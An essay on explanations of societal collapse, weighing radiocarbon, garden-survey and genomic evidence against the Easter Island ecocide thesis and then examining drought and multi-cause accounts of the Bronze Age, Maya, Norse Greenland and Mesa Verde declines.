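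Polynesians settled the island by about 1250. Over the following centuries they carved hundreds of giant statues, called moai, and built stone platforms, called ahu, for many of them. A palm forest once covered much of the land, but it had largely gone by the time Dutch ships arrived in 1722. European visitors in the eighteenth century put the population at between 1,500 and 3,000. The islanders looked like the remnant of a greater society because they were so few and lived on bare land among such large monuments.

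### What the thesis predicts

*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tests the thesis that Easter Island's society destroyed itself. According to this thesis, the islanders cleared the forest and killed off much of the wildlife to support a growing population of about 15,000. Resources ran short, leading to famine, war and, at the worst point, cannibalism. In the 1600s the population crashed and the carving of statues abruptly stopped. If the population fell from 15,000 to between 1,500 and 3,000, only 10 to 20 per cent survived.

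Each of these claims could be true without the others, and they predict different evidence. Deforestation should show up in the pollen in lake beds. A population of 15,000 would have needed enough farmland to feed it. A crash in the 1600s should have left fewer hearths and rubbish heaps from then on, and a mark in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. Platform building should have stopped at about the same time. Famine and war are harder to test, because people can starve and fight without most of them dying.

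Researchers agree that Easter Island was deforested, and disagree mainly about what happened to its population. Hunt and Lipo, the most persistent critics of the ecocide thesis, even call the deforestation an ecological catastrophe in *Revisiting Rapa Nui (Easter Island) "Ecocide"* (2009). But they argue that the population collapsed later, because Europeans brought disease and slave traders took people away. According to Binghamton University, where Lipo works, the two have since argued that rats may have done more than people to destroy the forest. Humans were still responsible in a sense, because the settlers had brought the rats, but that is very different from cutting down the last tree to move a statue.

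### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

Nobody counted the islanders before 1722, so archaeologists use radiocarbon dates as a proxy. More people light more fires and throw away more rubbish, which leaves more charcoal and bone to find and date. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, write the assumption as

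p(t) ∝ N(t),

where N(t) is the population in year t and p(t) is the probability that a sampled date comes from that year.

The assumption can fail in several ways. People may build monuments for reasons unrelated to population size, older material has had longer to decay, and archaeologists take more samples from some sites than from others. To correct for uneven sampling, they group dates from the same site that lie within, say, 50 years of one another, so that one large excavation isn't mistaken for a large population.

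A laboratory measures how much radioactive carbon remains in a sample and reports an age in radiocarbon years. These differ from calendar years because the amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied. Archaeologists convert them with a calibration curve built from tree rings and other material of known age. The conversion gives a range of possible calendar years, some more probable than others. Researchers add up these probabilities for all the samples and read the result, called a summed probability distribution, as a rough graph of relative population.

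The calibration curve can create peaks and troughs in this graph. Where the curve is steep, a measurement fixes the calendar date closely, but where it is flat, an equally good measurement fits many different years. Suppose a measurement fits 20 calendar years on a steep stretch and 100 on a flat one, all equally likely. Researchers often normalise their dates, which means scaling each range so that its probabilities add up to 1. The sample from the steep stretch then adds 0.05 to each of its 20 years, while the sample from the flat stretch adds 0.01 to each of its 100. A few samples from the steep stretch can therefore produce a tall spike, followed by a drop where the flat stretch begins, even if the population didn't change. If researchers leave the dates unnormalised, both samples have about the same height and the spike largely disappears.

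The curve for the southern hemisphere is steep between about 1375 and 1500 and then flattens out, which is where one team found a collapse.

### Two collapses or none

Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, summed 244 normalised dates from 95 sites and smoothed the result with a 100-year rolling average. They compared it with 1,000 simulations of linear population growth and inferred that the population fell twice before Europeans arrived, from 1430 to 1550 and from 1640 to 1700.

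To explain the falls, they used a logistic model, in which a population grows until it approaches the carrying capacity, the number of people the island can support. If r is the maximum growth rate and K is the carrying capacity, then

N(t) = N(t−1) × exp[r × (1 − N(t−1)/K)].

Each step in the model was 30 years, about one generation. With a constant K, the model accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the researchers' population curve. When they let K change with the amount of palm pollen, or with an index of Pacific climate used as a proxy for drought, the figure rose to 90 per cent.

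The model shows why the same drought could barely slow population growth at one time and cause a decline at another. Suppose r is 0.3 and drought cuts the carrying capacity from 1,000 to 800. A population of 200 still grows by 25 per cent over the next generation, instead of 27 per cent, but a population of 1,000 shrinks by 7 per cent. Lima and colleagues reasonably conclude that no one can judge the effect of a drought without knowing how crowded the island was.

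They present their results as support for the boom and collapse that the ecocide thesis predicts, but they explain it differently. They regard deforestation as a result of the demand for farmland and "not a cause in itself of population collapse". Instead, they attribute much of the damage to a drying climate and describe the islanders as resilient.

DiNapoli and colleagues tested the same four versions of the logistic model, with K either constant or dependent on palms, climate or both. They used 201 radiocarbon dates from 47 places, kept only those connected with housing or food, and grouped these into 110 independent samples. For each model, they drew 250,000 sets of parameters and worked out the population history that each set implied. From each history they sampled 110 simulated radiocarbon dates, gave them the same measurement errors as the real dates, calibrated them and added them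 up to make a curve. They then kept the 1,000 histories whose curves came closest to the curve from the real dates.

This method, approximate Bayesian computation, has a large advantage over Lima and colleagues' approach of fitting a model directly to the summed dates, because the simulated dates go through the same calibration curve as the real ones and so acquire the same false peaks. Under all four models, the population grew steadily until 1722, and the bumps in the real curve were no larger than those that chance and calibration produced in the simulations. Normalising the dates gave much the same result. Normalisation can create a false collapse, but it mainly misleads people who read the curve without simulating its errors.

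DiNapoli and colleagues also found problems in the earlier data. The settlement at Anakena appeared as about 15 separate sites because its name varied from record to record. About 70 dates came from ceremonial platforms, although Lima and colleagues had themselves argued that platforms show the course of a tradition and not the size of a population. Throughout the supposed collapse of 1430–1550, the curve was significantly above the straight line, so the collapse was the decline after a peak. That peak fell on a stretch of the calibration curve where normalised dates tend to form one. Any one of these problems would probably weaken the case for a collapse, and together they leave it very weak.

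Lima and colleagues had defended their sample by pointing out that Rapa Nui has at least as many dates, relative to its area and the length of time covered, as other places studied in the same way. But chance error depends on the number of dates, not on how densely they cover the ground, so ten dates from a small island are no better evidence of rises and falls in population than ten from a continent.

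### How large a crash would the dates reveal?

DiNapoli and colleagues go too far when they write that their conclusions "falsify claims of a population decline prior to European contact". They admit that they had too few dates to choose between their four models. Their estimates of the effects of palms and climate centred on zero, but the ranges were wide enough to include both harm and benefit. None of the models included a sudden crash, although the population could fall if the carrying capacity fell. The team also did not simulate an 80 per cent loss in the 1600s to check whether 110 samples would reveal it.

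The missing information is the test's statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size. As a rough estimate, 110 samples spread over the 650 years of the analysis come to about 17 a century, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about four. If a fifth of the people died, the number would drop to 13 or 14, which could easily be chance. If 80 per cent died, it would drop to three or four, which would be hard to miss. This estimate ignores population growth and the uncertainty of each date, and that uncertainty would blur a short crash. But the thesis requires a lasting crash, since the population was still small in 1722. The dates are therefore fairly good evidence against the thesis's crash but poor evidence against a milder decline.

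Earlier studies tested for a crash more directly. DiNapoli and colleagues report that the archaeologist Mulrooney simulated the dates that a collapse in about 1680 would leave, and found that the real dates from settlements did not fit. Stevenson and colleagues dated 428 pieces of obsidian, a volcanic glass, by how much water each had absorbed since someone cut it. They found no island-wide collapse, though people in some areas had begun to use the land less before Europeans came.

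### Could the island have fed 15,000 people?

Puleston and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the island could have grown enough food for about 17,500 people if its soil was rich in nitrogen, or 3,500 if it was poor. If 17,500 people did live there, most of them must have disappeared before 1722. The estimate depended on the extent of the rock gardens, where islanders covered the soil with stones or mixed broken rock into it. The stones kept the ground moist, sheltered the plants and added minerals.

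An earlier satellite survey estimated that the gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, but this included some roads and lava flows misidentified as gardens. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used shortwave infrared images, which show differences in minerals and moisture more clearly. They trained a computer model on gardens identified on foot, and it classified the landscape with 82 per cent accuracy. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens. They calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people, assuming plenty of nitrogen and continuous planting. Their average estimate across different assumptions was about 2,000 people. Adding half for fish and other crops raised this to about 3,000, which matches the reports of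 early visitors.

This calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. It uses an area of 760 hectares, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. The smaller figure is almost certainly the area mapped, because the paper describes that area as about a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, and 760 hectares would exceed that estimate. At the same yields, 76 hectares of rock gardens would feed at most about 390 people, fewer than the population that Europeans met. In that case, the islanders must have got most of their food in other ways, and the area of the gardens cannot set a limit on their number.

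According to Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?*, critics say that the survey missed known gardens, including some on the slopes of a large volcano, and left out other kinds of farming. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that modern building and ploughing have disturbed about 25 square kilometres, though they doubt that much of it held gardens. Their map weakens the case for 17,500 people, which relied on a much larger area of gardens, but it doesn't establish a reliable maximum population.

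### The genomes of fifteen islanders

DNA provides the strongest test. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders, using remains that collectors had taken to Paris in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The islanders were probably all born before the slave raids of the 1860s, so the raids should not have affected their DNA.

When a population shrinks, later generations inherit their DNA from fewer ancestors, so particular genetic variants occur together more often. From these associations, the team estimated how the effective population size had changed over 100 generations. Effective population size measures how strongly chance affects inheritance. It is usually much smaller than a headcount, so the team relied on its rises and falls rather than the absolute numbers. The estimate reached its lowest point about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 people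 were born, then rose steadily, with no dip in the 1600s.

The low point presumably reflects the few people who founded the population. But if the 15 were born in about 1800, as the team assumed, the low point falls in about 1000, some 250 years before people settled the island. The founders' ancestors may already have been few, or the method's dates may be only approximate. Because different histories can produce the same curve, the team simulated populations that went through one bottleneck, or sharp reduction, at settlement and another later. They varied the timing and severity of both bottlenecks and the growth rate, and analysed the simulated genomes in the same way as the real ones. As a second check, they compared the stretches of DNA that each person had inherited in identical form from both parents, which are more common in small populations.

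The table shows which crashes each test could exclude. The second column gives the population before the crash if 3,000 people survived it.

| Share of people left | Population before the crash | Main test | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30,000 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 20 per cent | 15,000 | Excluded | Excluded |
| 50 per cent | 6,000 | Excluded | Not excluded |
| 75 per cent | 4,000 | Not excluded | Not excluded |

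The simulations without a second bottleneck fitted best. Both tests exclude the crash in the ecocide thesis, in which only 10 to 20 per cent of the people survived, but not the loss of a quarter or a third of the population. The main test also gives a better upper limit on the earlier population than the gardens do. If 3,000 people lived on the island in 1722, and any earlier crash killed fewer than half the population, there were fewer than 6,000 people before it. This limit is approximate because effective population size does not follow the headcount exactly.

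The genomes add more to the case than another analysis of the radiocarbon dates would have. Hunt, Lipo and DiNapoli worked on both the 2021 radiocarbon study and the garden survey, but a separate team studied the DNA, and a false peak in the summed dates could not have affected that team's simulations. However, DNA cannot show whether people went hungry or fought. In Science Media Centre's *No genomic evidence for 'ecocide' on Rapa Nui*, the geneticist Phillip Wilcox praises the study but regrets that it did not use the islanders' oral histories of the supposed collapse.

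### The defenders' reply, and the drought

Defenders of the thesis have accused its critics of using evidence selectively. In *Respect versus contempt for evidence*, Flenley, Butler and Bahn complain that Hunt and Lipo ignored the accounts of early visitors such as Forster, who came with Captain Cook in 1774. The complaint is fair in principle, but Dutch and Spanish expeditions had already visited the island before Forster saw it, so his account is weak evidence about the 1600s. When Diamond replied to Hunt and Lipo in 2011, he rejected their views on the rats, the date of settlement and how the islanders moved the statues, and said that essentially all the other archaeologists working on the island considered them wrong, according to RealKM's *Collapse of the Easter Island ecocide theory*. That is no longer true. Davis and colleagues note that many researchers there have since given up the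 idea of a collapse before European contact, though it remains popular among ecologists and mathematicians.

Anyone arguing for a collapse today would do best to concede the size of the population and point to the changes in society. *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (Stein, Curtin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence for these changes. Platform building peaked between 1350 and 1450 and slowly declined from about 1550. Chiefs had owed their power to descent from the first settlers, whom the moai honoured, but under the Birdman cult that replaced the old order, they won it through a ritual athletic contest. The island's spiritual centre moved from Rano Raraku, the lake beside the statue quarry, to another crater lake, Rano Kao.

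Lima and colleagues describe the later political system as much simpler than the earlier one. If they are right, the island lost complexity before Europeans arrived, which could count as a collapse under Diamond's definition even if the population held steady. It fits Tainter's definition badly, because the change seems to have taken much longer than a few decades. The old customs did not end abruptly either. Scientific American reports DiNapoli's earlier finding that people were still building and using platforms when the Dutch arrived, though not everyone was convinced.

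Drought may help to explain the changes. Rull (2024), in *The Rapa Nui Little Ice Age drought*, argues that a long dry period between about 1520 and 1720 dried up the lake at Rano Raraku and left Rano Kao as the island's only lake. The rock at Rano Kao is too hard for carving moai, so moving there would have hastened the end of statue carving. Drought also made the forest easier to burn and slower to grow back, while clearing the land worsened the drought's effects. Rull does not rule out small declines in population, but he places the true collapse after European contact.

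Stein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of the drought. Plants build hydrogen from rainwater into the wax on their leaves, and rain on Rapa Nui contains less of the heavy form of hydrogen in years with many large storms. Old leaf wax from Rano Kao and from Rano Aroi, a wetland, indicates that rainfall dropped in about 1550 and stayed low for more than a century. The team estimates the drop at 600 to 800 millimetres a year. The island now receives about 1,100 millimetres a year, and a recent drought that cut this by about 370 dried out Rano Raraku. The timing looks reliable because the two records agree with each other and with a gap in the sediment of Rano Raraku. The size of the drop is much less certain. The team calculated it from the modern relationship between rainfall and the hydrogen, in which rainfall accounts for only about 27 per cent of the hydrogen's yearly variation.

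The new dates weaken Lima and colleagues' argument that a drying climate partly caused both of the collapses they identified. The first ran from 1430 to 1550 and ended before rainfall dropped sharply. At Rano Kao, the wettest conditions in the record came in about 1470, during this supposed collapse.

Researchers still don't know how the drought changed society. In Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), Stein says it may have worsened soil erosion, reduced the supply of drinking water or slowed plant growth. But the islanders also drank groundwater that seeps out along the coast, and this kept flowing during the recent drought after Rano Raraku and Rano Aroi had dried out. So far the argument rests mainly on the drought and the social changes happening at about the same time. Many other environmental explanations of collapse have the same weakness.

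### What is left of the thesis

Both sides agree that the island lost its forest, but they disagree about how much harm this did. Lima and colleagues cite evidence of widespread soil erosion between 1200 and 1650. DiNapoli and colleagues cite research that found no catastrophic erosion, and they argue that clearing the palms made room for more productive gardens.

Outsiders caused the island's best-documented population collapse, which came later and is not in doubt. Slave raiders from Peru carried off about one islander in three during the 1860s, and very few came home. Smallpox then killed most of those who remained, leaving about 110 islanders, less than 4 per cent of a population of 3,000. That is a worse loss than the one in the ecocide thesis.

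The evidence refutes a crash in the 1600s that killed 80 to 90 per cent of the people. It also makes an earlier population of 15,000 very unlikely and counts against a sudden end to platform building. A smaller decline remains possible, as do local famines and wars. But many societies have survived such hardships, and without the crash they would not show that the islanders destroyed themselves.

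The thesis lasted partly because the landscape really was bare, which made the rest of the story seem plausible. Researchers made progress by testing the claims about food, population and monuments separately. The DNA study was particularly useful because it simulated the supposed population crash and checked that the method would detect it. Anyone testing rival accounts of an AI disaster would likewise need to check that their method could detect an event before treating the absence of evidence as proof that it had not happened.

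Some critics of the thesis have since made the opposite mistake, overstating the evidence that the population was stable. Stein and colleagues write that the evidence "now makes clear" that it was stable through the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and they cite the DNA study among their sources. That study rules out the loss of half the population or more, but neither of its tests rules out the loss of a third.

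## Why do single-cause explanations of collapse keep failing?

Single-cause explanations usually don't explain why the same cause did not ruin neighbouring societies, or the same society earlier. Drought alone, for example, doesn't explain why some Maya cities in the dry north of the Yucatán peninsula flourished while cities in the wetter south emptied, or why the Hittites of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, coped with drought for centuries before the one that may have caused their collapse. Many explanations also depend on two events having happened at about the same time, and better dating can show that they were decades apart.

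Most collapses covered a far larger area than Easter Island, and scholars have proposed more causes for them than the evidence can separate.

### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC, Egypt, the Hittite Empire and the palace states of Mycenaean Greece were part of a trade network that spanned the eastern Mediterranean. Within a few generations the Hittite Empire had broken up, the Greek palaces lay in ruins, and fire had destroyed trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast. Egypt survived but was much weaker. Scholars have blamed drought, earthquakes, raiders from the sea, revolts and the breakdown of trade.

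Knapp and Manning (2016), in *Crisis in Context*, doubt that any one explanation could cover all the changes, since they took nearly a century and a half and affected about 6 million square kilometres. Each of the usual explanations also has its own problems.

The evidence for raiders comes from Egyptian records. In one inscription, the pharaoh Ramesses III says that the "Sea Peoples" destroyed the Hittites and others before they attacked Egypt. But he was describing his own victory and had reason to make the enemy sound formidable. Excavators also now think that the royal administration had emptied the Hittite capital, Hattusa, before the city burned.

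Earthquakes are common in the region, and the geophysicist Amos Nur and his colleagues have suggested that an "earthquake storm", a series of connected earthquakes over decades, caused much of the destruction between about 1225 and 1175 BC. The main objection, Middleton reports, is that earlier earthquakes had not brought down the palace states. The eastern Roman Empire also lasted another thousand years after an earthquake in AD 365 that, according to ancient writers, ruined more than a hundred towns on Crete.

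The evidence for revolt is weaker. Some archaeologists think life was less burdensome after the palaces fell, which would have given the palaces' subjects a motive to rebel but does not show that they did. Trade certainly shrank, but it would have shrunk anyway once the palaces that organised so much of it had fallen.

Part of the difficulty is that different causes can produce the same result (equifinality), which also made it hard to tell why Rome's emperors debased their coins. Raiders, rebels and an earthquake that overturned the lamps could each leave a palace as fallen walls and ash, so an excavator who finds the ash knows that the palace burned, but not why. Sometimes a further detail helps separate the causes. At Hattusa, people had cleared out the buildings before the fire, which makes a surprise attack unlikely.

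Drought is easier to test because it leaves traces away from the ruins. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, measured the rings of about 18 junipers that ancient builders had used at Gordion, 230 kilometres west of Hattusa. Junipers grow less in dry years. At a modern weather station near Gordion, about 6 per cent of years bring less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, so the team took the lowest 6 per cent of growth values in the ancient wood as a sign of equally bad years. Between about 1270 and 1135 BC, such years came two or more in a row only once, from 1198 to 1196 BC, give or take three years. Carbon isotopes in four of the trees also point to dry conditions at about that time. Farmers in the region normally stored enough to survive one bad harvest but probably not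 three, and most of the Hittite heartland was too far from the sea to import grain in bulk.

The timing of the drought closely fits the end of the Hittite empire. The last known Hittite king took the throne around 1207 BC, and Ramesses III's inscription, from either 1188 or 1177 BC, lists the Hittites among the defeated. Even so, Manning and colleagues conclude only that the drought contributed to the collapse, and accept that they cannot establish direct causation.

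The tree rings give good reason for this caution, because they show three runs of three extremely dry years in seven centuries, in 1494–1492, 1198–1196 and 871–869 BC, and the Hittite kingdom survived the first. The second drought may have been harder to endure, because at least half of the 12 years from 1198 to 1187 BC were among the driest fifth of years. But the Hittites had also changed by then. They had cleared a great deal of land, which eroded the soil, and they relied on cereals for both food and taxes. Rival branches of the ruling family had been quarrelling for much of the thirteenth century.

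Historians distinguish between a vulnerability, a long-standing weakness that makes a society prone to collapse, and a trigger, the event that sets off the collapse. Neither explains much alone, because a healthy state can survive a drought that would destroy a weak one, and a weak state can last a long time without a trigger. People who argue over whether drought or bad government ended the Hittite Empire may both be right, because they may be answering different questions. The drought could explain why the empire fell around 1200 BC and not in 1150, and its weaknesses could explain why it fell at all.

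### Is "everything at once" an explanation?

The archaeologist Eric Cline took this reasoning further in *1177 B.C.* (2014). He argues that the Bronze Age states could have survived any one of these shocks, but not several in quick succession. Because the states depended on one another for metals, grain and luxuries, trouble in one soon spread to others, and the effects multiplied.

This explanation is more plausible than any single cause. It also explains why earthquakes, famines and raids had all struck before without the same result. *Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, Chase and colleagues, 2020) recommends a similar approach, treating past societies as complex systems that work at several levels and at different speeds. For example, a drought can ruin a harvest in one summer, while confidence in a king may take a generation to fade.

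A list of every possible cause explains very little. Five possible causes allow 31 combinations of one or more, and a historian who may choose any of them can account for almost any collapse. Adding that the causes interacted doesn't help unless somebody can say how. Knapp and Manning ask for this. They point out that people, not the weather, were mainly responsible for the destruction, so even someone who proves that there was a drought still has to show how dry fields led to burning cities.

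Historians can test some of those steps. Ancient texts hint that Ugarit and other ports held back grain when the Hittites needed it. If so, a drought in Anatolia might have led to hunger, then to fighting over food, and then to the loss of tax revenue and soldiers. This is a better explanation than a list of causes because historians could find that one of the steps did not happen, or happened in the wrong order. Cline's version also depends on the order of events, but Knapp and Manning complain that his dates are best guesses and make the sequence "too smoothly linked for comfort".

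### Did the drought come before the fire?

Explanations of collapse can depend heavily on dating, as they do at Tell Tweini, a site on the Syrian coast about 40 kilometres south of Ugarit. A team led by David Kaniewski studied pollen from the area and concluded that an abrupt drought had caused crop failures, and later that the drought, the raids and the wider crisis were all "the same event". They dated the town's destruction to between 1194 and 1190 BC.

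Knapp and Manning reanalysed the radiocarbon dates from Kaniewski's team and got much wider ranges. They estimated that the wet period before the drought ended between 1278 and 1160 BC, and that the town was destroyed between 1182 and 1111 BC. Each range has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true date, so the chance that both do is less than a half. The range for the destruction does not include the years that Kaniewski's team had proposed.

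Suppose all the same that both ranges are right, and that every year within each is equally likely. The ranges overlap for only 22 years, from 1182 to 1160 BC, so the town could have burned before the drought only if both events fell within those years. The chance of that is

½ × (22/118) × (22/71) ≈ 0.03.

So the drought probably came first, which supports the theory. But the gap between the two events could be as long as 167 years, and on average it is more than 70. There is only about a 5 per cent chance that they happened within ten years of each other. A drought that began 70 years before a fire might have weakened the town, or the townspeople might have adapted to it long before anybody attacked.

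Knapp and Manning also give a wider range for the end of the wet period, from 1310 to 1106 BC, which is more likely to contain the true date. With this range, the chance that the town burned before the drought rises from 3 to about 20 per cent, and the chance that the two came within ten years of each other is still only about 10 per cent. These figures are rough, because the real probabilities are not spread evenly across the range. But they are enough to show that the pollen and the ruins are compatible with a drought that caused the disaster, one that had been going on for generations when the town burned, or one that had not started yet.

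Even when two events clearly do coincide, it may be luck. If droughts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that at least one begins in a given period of w years is

1 − e^(−rw).

The Gordion trees recorded three extreme three-year droughts in 701 years, and the Hittite Empire ended within about 30 years. The formula gives a 12 per cent chance that one of those droughts would begin in those 30 years by coincidence. That is low enough to make the match interesting but too high to rule out coincidence. The chance would be much higher if the droughts were common or the date of the collapse were vague.

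### Drought and the Maya cities

Between about AD 750 and 1050, the Maya kings of the southern lowlands stopped putting up monuments, and people abandoned many of their cities. Richardson Gill blamed a series of exceptionally severe droughts. He and his colleagues identified four phases of abandonment, around 760, 810, 860 and 910, in which millions of people died of hunger and thirst. In their view, the Maya could have done nothing to save themselves.

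Much of the evidence for these droughts came from lakes in northern Yucatán, but the collapse is clearest, and came earliest, in the wetter south. Middleton describes the Petexbatun region, where trouble began in the late seventh century and lasted more than a hundred years, as rival cities fought one another and people moved away. Local studies found no sign of a change in climate or of famine there at the time. Several northern cities, closer to the lakes where the drought evidence was found, were enjoying "a time of great activity" during those years and declined later.

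The favoured explanation for population decline at the southern Maya city of Itzan changed quickly. One study tracked the city's population using traces of human faeces in mud from a lake beside it. CTV News' *How climate change affected the population of this Maya settlement* reported that the study confirmed drought had caused the population to fall three times, including between 730 and 900. Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, then examined the same core of mud for hydrogen in leaf wax, which reflects local rainfall. The population did fall sharply in the ninth and tenth centuries, but they found no evidence of drought. Over the whole record, the hydrogen varied only 40 per cent as much as at a lake 95 kilometres to the north-east. They think rain from nearby mountains kept Itzan's climate steady.

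Their samples are 50 to 100 years apart, so a drought of ten or fifteen years could have fallen between two of them. The study is much stronger evidence against a drought that lasted for generations than against a short, severe one. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that drought elsewhere may have hurt Itzan indirectly, through war, refugees and lost trade. This is quite possible, since the Maya cities were closely connected. But this explanation needs to be used carefully, because a theory in which drought explains the collapse of cities with or without a drought of their own is hard to prove wrong.

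The case for drought has become stronger in the north. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, studied a stalagmite that grew about a millimetre a year. Around a dozen samples from each layer let them separate wet seasons from dry ones. Between 871 and 1021 they found eight droughts in which the summer rains were poor for at least three years running. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, longer than any drought in the region's written records between 1500 and 1900. In colonial times, famines that followed drought and failed maize harvests killed an estimated 20 to 50 per cent of the Maya population.

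The city of Uxmal, 51 kilometres from the cave, had no permanent water and depended on reservoirs and cisterns. Its last carved date is 907, and its political system seems to have ended around 950, soon after the longest drought. Chichén Itzá went through the same droughts, but its newer district prospered until late in the tenth century, perhaps because the city collected tribute over a wide area and could trade for maize. The city declined only in the eleventh century. If these dates are right, the droughts triggered collapse in Uxmal but not in Chichén Itzá because Uxmal was more vulnerable. But archaeologists still disagree about the chronology of Chichén Itzá, so the contrast between the cities may be weaker than these dates suggest.

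Eight severe droughts in 150 years also make coincidences very likely. An uncertainty of 50 years is fairly ordinary for a radiocarbon date, and by the formula above, a period that long has a 93 per cent chance of including the start of at least one drought. Someone who dates the end of a northern city to within 50 years and then finds a drought in the same period has learned almost nothing about why the city ended.

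The Maya carved exact dates on their inscriptions, but the stalagmite's dates could be off by six years either way. James and colleagues place two of the droughts at 899–905 and 912–916, so Uxmal's last known inscription falls between them. If the true dates are six years later, the first drought ran from 905 to 911 and the inscription falls in the middle of it. If they are six years earlier, the inscription falls in the second drought. The lengths of the droughts and the gaps between them would stay the same, because the team counted the stalagmite's layers one by one. We can therefore be fairly sure that carving at Uxmal stopped during a period of repeated droughts, but not whether it stopped during one of the droughts or between them.

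Drought was probably one of the main reasons Uxmal and its neighbours declined. But it does not explain well how the collapse began in the south-west, where war came first and evidence for drought is missing. Many separate Maya cities failed over about three centuries, though the phrase "the Maya collapse" makes this sound like one event with one cause.

### Why did the Norse leave Greenland?

Norse Greenland is the standard example of a society that failed to adapt. Farmers from Iceland settled there in the late tenth century, in two districts, the Western and Eastern Settlements. The western one emptied near the end of the fourteenth century and the eastern one about a hundred years later. In Diamond's account, the Norse clung to European farming, ruined their fragile pastures and refused to learn from the Inuit, who survived the same cold, and the Eastern Settlement ended violently.

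Nobody has found evidence of this violence. Middleton mentions one farm in the Western Settlement where people may have died in their home, but excavators found no bodies there. He also points out that the Norse did adapt. They made tools from bone when they ran short of metal, and kept smaller animals in smaller buildings. Isotopes in their skeletons show that the early settlers ate mainly food from the land, but by the end many people got more than half their food from the sea, much of it probably seal. They did not adopt the Inuit way of life, but few farming peoples have ever abandoned their own because their neighbours had a better one.

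Researchers have also proposed other causes. The settlers paid for imports such as iron by selling walrus ivory, and studies of the surviving ivory suggest that over time hunters had to travel farther north for smaller animals. European demand for ivory may also have fallen. In 2022, researchers led by Boyang Zhao reported that mud from a lake in the Eastern Settlement showed little sign of cooling. They did find a long drying trend, which would have reduced the hay that cattle needed in winter. Rising seas may have flooded some of the land along the shore.

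Greenland may be a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. Suppose the colony needed both hay and ships from Europe to survive, and that drought ruined the hay in the same generation that the ships stopped coming. Either loss alone would have ended the colony. Historians often test a cause by asking whether the same thing would have happened without it. By that test, neither the drought nor the loss of trade would count as a cause, even though between them they ended the colony.

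Cline's account of the Bronze Age collapse describes the opposite case. If no shock was enough alone, removing any one of them might have saved the palaces. An archaeologist could easily mistake one case for the other, since both leave evidence of several troubles at about the same time. A comparable society that had one of the troubles without the other can help distinguish them. For Greenland, the closest is Iceland, where Norse farmers also suffered from cold and badly eroded soil but kept trading with Europe and survived. This suggests that isolation contributed a good deal to the collapse in Greenland, but Iceland also had a milder climate and far more people.

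There may also have been no disaster, if Middleton is right that the Norse left in an orderly way as the colony became less able to support the life they wanted. The settlements had lasted almost 500 years. If a few young families left a small colony each decade, too few people would eventually remain to run the farms, and no single year or cause would stand out.

### Explanations and the worries of the day

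People have been explaining collapses for more than 3,000 years. In a review, Tainter sorts their explanations into ten categories and finds that they "wax and wane in popularity according to the issues of the day". The most common kind leaves out what people did and treats the collapse as bad luck.

The history of the drought theory is a good example. Rhys Carpenter suggested in 1966 that drought and famine had ended Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite state. In 1982 the climatologist Weiss looked for a modern drought with the same geographical pattern and found one in the weather of January 1972, though he admitted that this proved nothing about the Bronze Age. Interest in the subject then faded, but it returned around the turn of the century as people grew more worried about global warming. By 2012 a New Scientist headline called climate change "the great civilization destroyer".

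Journal editors may encourage single-cause explanations. Middleton thinks that editors at the most prominent scientific journals prefer new and definite results, and that newspapers take their stories from those journals. A paper that attributes a collapse to drought therefore reaches far more people than a cautious one in an archaeological journal.

The drought theory suits our own time, but that is only a slight reason to doubt it. People's reasons for asking a question have no bearing on what happened in 1200 BC. Concern about the climate has also brought funding for research, which has helped to produce far better records of ancient rainfall, and some of these, like the one from Itzan, have counted against drought. The archaeologist Sturt Manning helped to write both the severe criticism of the Bronze Age drought theory in 2016 and the tree-ring study that supported a version of it in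 2023. Global warming was a public worry in both years, but by 2023 he had a record with a date for every ring.

Fashion does more harm by influencing which ideas researchers test and how easily they accept them. If a hundred researchers look for droughts around the time of collapses and nobody looks for droughts in societies that carried on as usual, the published record will make drought seem more dangerous than it was. The remedy is to demand as much evidence for a fashionable theory as for an unfashionable one.

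The same suspicion applies to people who reject environmental causes. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, reports that environmental determinism has become less acceptable among archaeologists. It may deserve to be, but an unacceptable explanation can still be right about a particular place. In his earlier review, he suggested that archaeologists might underrate natural disasters because most archaeologists in rich countries have never lived through one. The suspicion also applies to Tainter, who published his theory of costly complexity in 1988, after years of public argument about energy shortages and the size of government.

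### When the dates are good enough

One case in the American Southwest shows that climate evidence can sometimes establish a cause. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (Ortman, 2026) describes how Pueblo farmers left the area around Mesa Verde, in what is now Colorado. About 26,000 people lived there in 1260, and probably nobody did by 1285.

The dates here are exceptionally precise. When a roof beam's outermost ring survives, researchers can tell the exact year someone cut the tree down, and they have thousands of such beams. Tree rings also provide yearly estimates of rainfall, so researchers can compare the climate and the building work almost year by year. At Tell Tweini, the dates of the drought and the destruction are each uncertain by many decades.

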